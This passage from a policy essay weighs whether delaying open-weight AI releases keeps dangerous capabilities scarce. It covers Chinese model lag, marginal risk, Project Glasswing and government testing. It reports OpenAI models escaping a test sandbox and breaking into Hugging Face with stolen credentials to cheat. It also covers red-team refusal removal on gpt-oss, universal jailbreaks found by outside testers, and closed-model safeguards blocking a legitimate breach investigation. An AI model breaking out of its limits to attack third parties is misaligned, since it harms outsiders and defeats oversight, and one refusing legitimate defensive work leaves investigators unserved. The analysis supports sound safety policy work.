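Other long-run comparisons differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that uses the Intelligence Index, shows the lag peaking near ten months with DeepSeek V3 and then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows the gap at its smallest around R1 and growing since. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued in August 2026 that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap across the whole period. Old tests become so easy that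 they no longer separate the models. For example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition maths problems.

The chip gap that Amodei wanted did appear. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If costs still fell fourfold a year, a lab with a seventh of its rival's computing power would be about 17 months behind, more than twice any lag in the table. But national totals are a crude guide to what one lab spends on one model, and followers can copy methods that the leaders had to discover. Amodei was right that the American lead would last, but the chip shortage has not yet made it long. The forecast about millions of chips runs to the end of 2027, so it could still come true.

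### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss test

A lag in months does not measure how much harm a lab's own release would add to what existing models and tools make possible. To estimate this marginal risk, a lab has to choose a baseline and test its model in the most dangerous form an attacker could give it. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with such a baseline.

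*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing the model in August 2025. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

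They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with existing open models, including DeepSeek's updated R1, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might add slightly to what people could do in biology with existing open models, but it did not substantially advance the open frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

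The Chinese models made that decision easier. The newest were only weeks old, and without them the same test would have shown a larger step up from existing open models. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI had trained its own model to do harm but tested the rival models mostly unmodified. General capability scores are consistent with the result. In Epoch AI's data, the July 2025 Qwen3 model scores 145.8 and the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8.

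Assessing marginal risk is a problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI compares gpt-oss with Kimi K2, Moonshot can then compare its next model with gpt-oss, and each finds that its own model adds little risk. For example, if ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%, even though no single lab did anything alarming. Tse and colleagues raise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

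A lab deciding only about its own model can fairly reply that the other nine releases would happen anyway, which gives the argument against delay some force. But this is a poor rule for all labs to follow, since each would be using the others as its excuse. Labs could partly address this by also comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier, so that the small steps become visible.

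### How long a delay keeps a capability scarce

The lag sets a limit on what a staged release can withhold. Suppose the best open models are L months behind the frontier, the Western lab's model is r months behind it, and the lab offers API access for S months before publishing the weights. The API stage then keeps the capability out of open circulation for at most

min(S, max(0, L − r)) months.

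L − r is the time until an open model catches up with the lab's model. If it is negative, an open model has already caught up and delaying release withholds nothing. If it is longer than S, the scarcity ends when the lab publishes its model, before an open model catches up.

As an illustration, suppose the stage lasts six months (S = 6) and Chinese open models lag the frontier by four (L = 4). Staging a model at the frontier (r = 0) then gains four months, and the last two months of the stage withhold nothing. Staging a model already five months behind gains no time. With the eight-month lag that CAISI found for V4 Pro, staging the frontier model would gain the full six months, and with the two-month lag that Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro, it would gain two. If a lab's unreleased model is two months ahead of the public frontier, r is −2, and staging it with L = 4 again gains six months.

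Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model published on 1 December 2026, is a real case near the bottom of the range. Raschka puts it 175 days behind the frontier on that day, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Delaying Ergo would therefore not have withheld any general capability that wasn't already available.

The formula assumes that the next Chinese model will take as long to catch up as the last one did. AISI warns against this inference for hacking, because its results do not show whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. The formula also assumes that the dangerous skill has the same lag as the scores used to measure L. The table gives no lag for biology, where a lab would most want to know it.

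Two more assumptions are that the lab's safeguards work during the API stage and that rivals learn little from the hosted model. A capability is not scarce if any customer can misuse it through the API. If a Chinese lab can train on the model's answers, API access shortens L, and the releasing lab would keep the capability scarce for longer by testing the model privately first.

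## What a delay by a Western lab can still buy

On most private tests, Chinese open models trail the frontier by four to eight months, so a Western lab that delays releasing its weights can keep a new capability scarce for a few months at best. Those months help if defenders use them. A delay can also help when the capability is already available elsewhere, because the lab and outside testers can examine the model while the lab can still withdraw it.

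### Adaptation buffers

An adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when a society can prepare for misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes using this time well instead of trying to stop capabilities from spreading. She agrees that terrorists will try to use AI to hack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that one success could be catastrophic. Earlier, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang concluded that governments should keep models that could help them from spreading by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards.

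Toner's objection rests on the falling cost of matching a given level of performance, which Amodei also described. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

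She does support short delays. She values the current pattern, in which labs keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, because it lengthens the buffer. Earlier warning, for example from trials of how much a model helps novices with biology, also lengthens it. Her suggestions for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine.

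Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Four to eight months is enough to patch a web browser but far from enough to develop a universal flu vaccine. The case for delay is therefore stronger for hacking risks than for biological ones, unless work on biological defences is already under way.

### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on what defenders do with a head start comes from restricted access. Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April and said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in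 OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system, and the maintainers had fixed it before the announcement.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare. A week later it offered the public Fable 5, a related model that passes some risky requests to an older, weaker one, and let existing partners upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply.

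Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The first came sooner. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, and Anthropic's researchers later estimated that similar hacking skill arrived five months after the April announcement.

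Five months is a short time for the work involved. Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. Customers then have to install the repairs, which *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published by Just Security, says takes weeks to months. A big software company could find a flaw and release a fix well within five months, but many of its customers would still be exposed when that time ran out.

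The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, doubts that the buffer lasted even that long. Its *Model Panic* argues that the capability spread "within weeks", citing comparable results that the security firms AISLE and Vidoc got from older open-weight models. If so, Glasswing restricted one model while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

The two studies show less than that. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes tests in which AISLE cut the faulty function out of a program, told models how the program used it, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight models, most of them open, found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Only one, gpt-oss-120b, fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. When AISLE later showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code, gpt-oss-120b was again the only one to call it safe every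 time. Fort says the tests do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and no open-weight ones. Vidoc gave the models the file to examine, and at least one of them found the right flaw in three of five cases. Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full attack on FreeBSD. Both firms sell AI tools for finding flaws, so they have a reason to argue that customers don't need Mythos.

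Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at building attacks, but its advantage at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but some of that increase may be due to the money Anthropic and OpenAI put into the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. In July, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building working attacks.

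R Street's objection therefore supports restriction in one way. Defenders who weren't invited could already do much of the searching with public models, while the skill attackers need most remained scarce.

A second complaint is that Glasswing helped companies that were already strong. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia had early access while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for it. Starting with such companies makes sense because a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. But Just Security notes that schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems that no longer get fixes.

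Ee and Kraprayoon (*Beyond Glasswing*, 2026) compare a buffer that nobody uses to China's zero-Covid policy. The policy kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people were vaccinated in that time, and many died when it ended. The paper recommends that governments identify the most exposed services, pay for tools that suit a hospital or a waterworks, and send engineers to install them. Anthropic's June expansion does some of this, but the company expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need such tools.

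If a lab sells API access to everyone for six months before publishing its weights, attackers and defenders get the same start, apart from whatever misuse the lab's filters stop. To give defenders a head start, the lab would have to give them the model first and help them use it, as Anthropic did.

### Finding faults while the model can still be withdrawn

A lab can learn about its own model during a delay even if a rival has published something equally capable. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models, one of them unreleased, with their refusals reduced, and learned that the models would break into another company's systems to cheat. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that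 Hugging Face might have the answers, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to get them.

This discovery is useful regardless of what Chinese labs have published, because someone who gives an OpenAI model an innocent task doesn't want it to attack a third party. The episode also shows that a lab can learn a lot before any customer has access to a model, and that testing can do damage.

Outsiders find flaws that a lab's own testers miss. Testers at the safety organisation Far.ai examined Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's refusals on almost any subject. Because both models are closed, xAI and Google can still fix these flaws.

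A rival's release reduces the value of what a lab learns during a delay. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak. The models came back after 18 days with additional safeguards. But Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the withdrawal and soon released its weights. GLM-5.2 refused nothing when the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on hacking and dangerous biology. An attacker shut out of Fable 5 could use GLM-5.2 instead, although it was much worse at building attacks.

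Kimi K3 is a rare case in which outsiders published their findings between a model's API launch and the release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, about a week after the launch and four days before the weights. The two institutes found K3 much worse at hacking than the best American models but better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model. In one of ten attempts, it completed an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking skill on a single benchmark.

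The assessment does not seem to have changed the release. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Four days would have been too short to retrain the model anyway.

The findings may have influenced the next model. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training data for K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October, and said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026)). Chinese officials were also worried about malicious code by then, so the British and American testers may deserve little of the credit. A Western lab's closed stage therefore has to be long enough for testers to finish and for the lab to act on their findings.

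### Government testing

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to show powerful models to the federal government before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Officials will use classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model would qualify, then give the government access for up to 30 days before even trusted partners get it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as making licensing mandatory. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 under export controls, ten days after the signing, may have made volunteering look wiser.

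The threshold depends on what a model can do, not how its developer distributes it, so an American lab planning to publish weights could presumably volunteer. But according to The Next Web, the framework does not cover open models so far. This is odd, since testing before release matters most when the release is irreversible. Chinese labs have little reason to give the US government unreleased models, so K3 or GLM-5.3 would have gone untested under the framework even if it covered open models.

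Government testing doesn't require a staged release. A lab could give officials the model for 30 days and then publish the weights on the day the public first gets access. But the lab might learn little from the testing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers may get limited insight into how officials evaluate their models. If officials don't describe the faults they find, the lab can't use the testing to fix them.

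An API stage adds testers who need no security clearance and can publish what they find. Restricted access allows less of this public testing. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier complains that the public saw only selected successes. Anthropic reported that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its predecessor, but the public could not tell how often it raised false alarms.

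### What a delay costs

The R Street Institute argues that every American restriction sends users to Chinese models. Its main example is the 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which let developers in Jakarta or Nairobi see that Washington could switch off an American model. A staged release is much less drastic because people can use the model throughout. The lab loses only users who need the weights, such as firms that keep their data in-house, but some of them may not come back once they have built on Qwen or Kimi.

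How many users a lab loses by delaying a release depends on how good its model is. A six-month delay loses many users if the model would be the best downloadable one in the world, but if it trails the Chinese models, most of those users already had a better option. The second case is common, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes powerful American alternatives as limited at best.

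The July breach showed how safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone there knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, describes the company's attempt to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first sent them to leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The stolen credentials in the records did not leave the company during this analysis.

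Critics of restriction have cited this episode. Willison thinks limits on closed models may be making people less safe. An article for the think tank CEPA credits the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with "defusing the danger", which overstates its role. Another AI system helped detect the intrusion, and Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened. Hugging Face writes that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

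GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time. If Western labs had been the only ones publishing weights, and had staged their releases, Hugging Face would have had to use an older, weaker model. Labs can reduce this disadvantage by approving defenders in advance for versions that block fewer requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do. That doesn't help a company that hasn't applied before the attack, or one that can't send its data outside the company.

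People who work on these risks disagree about how much open models favour defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's claim is probably right for companies with engineers like Hugging Face's but overstated for hospitals.

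### What Western labs have chosen

On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares crashed, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Reddit users that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's top priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later but has kept its strongest models closed.

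Meta, known for its open-weight Llama models, offered Muse Spark through an API in 2026 and promised weights only for a later version. People can therefore test one model but will download another, as with R1-Lite and R1, so this is not quite a staged release. Amazon published the weights of Ergo in December and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models ("Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights," The Rundown AI, December 2026). Ergo was too far behind the frontier for a delay to keep its general abilities scarce, but it was still worth testing for faults specific to it.

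These choices suggest that American companies publish what they can spare and keep the rest. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons to withhold a model, which makes the companies' motives hard to judge. *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, in The Decoder, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was also holding Mythos back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

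### Would banning Chinese models help?

If Chinese releases undo the effect of a Western delay, one response is to ban them. Axios reports that in 2025 the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped both plans. Some of them have since left, and the success of Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. Sources told Axios to expect quieter pressure, such as procurement rules and public warnings about hidden weaknesses in Chinese models, instead of an outright ban.

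A ban could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not keep the weights from attackers. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but CEPS notes that people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. CEPS would rather put legal duties on the sites that distribute models. That might stop casual users, but people also share copies through mirror sites and file-sharing networks in countries that would ignore an American or European order. A rule about which model to use will not deter a criminal who is already breaking the law by attacking a hospital.

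Most of the companies that obeyed the ban would be legitimate. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach, while an attacker abroad could have kept using the model.
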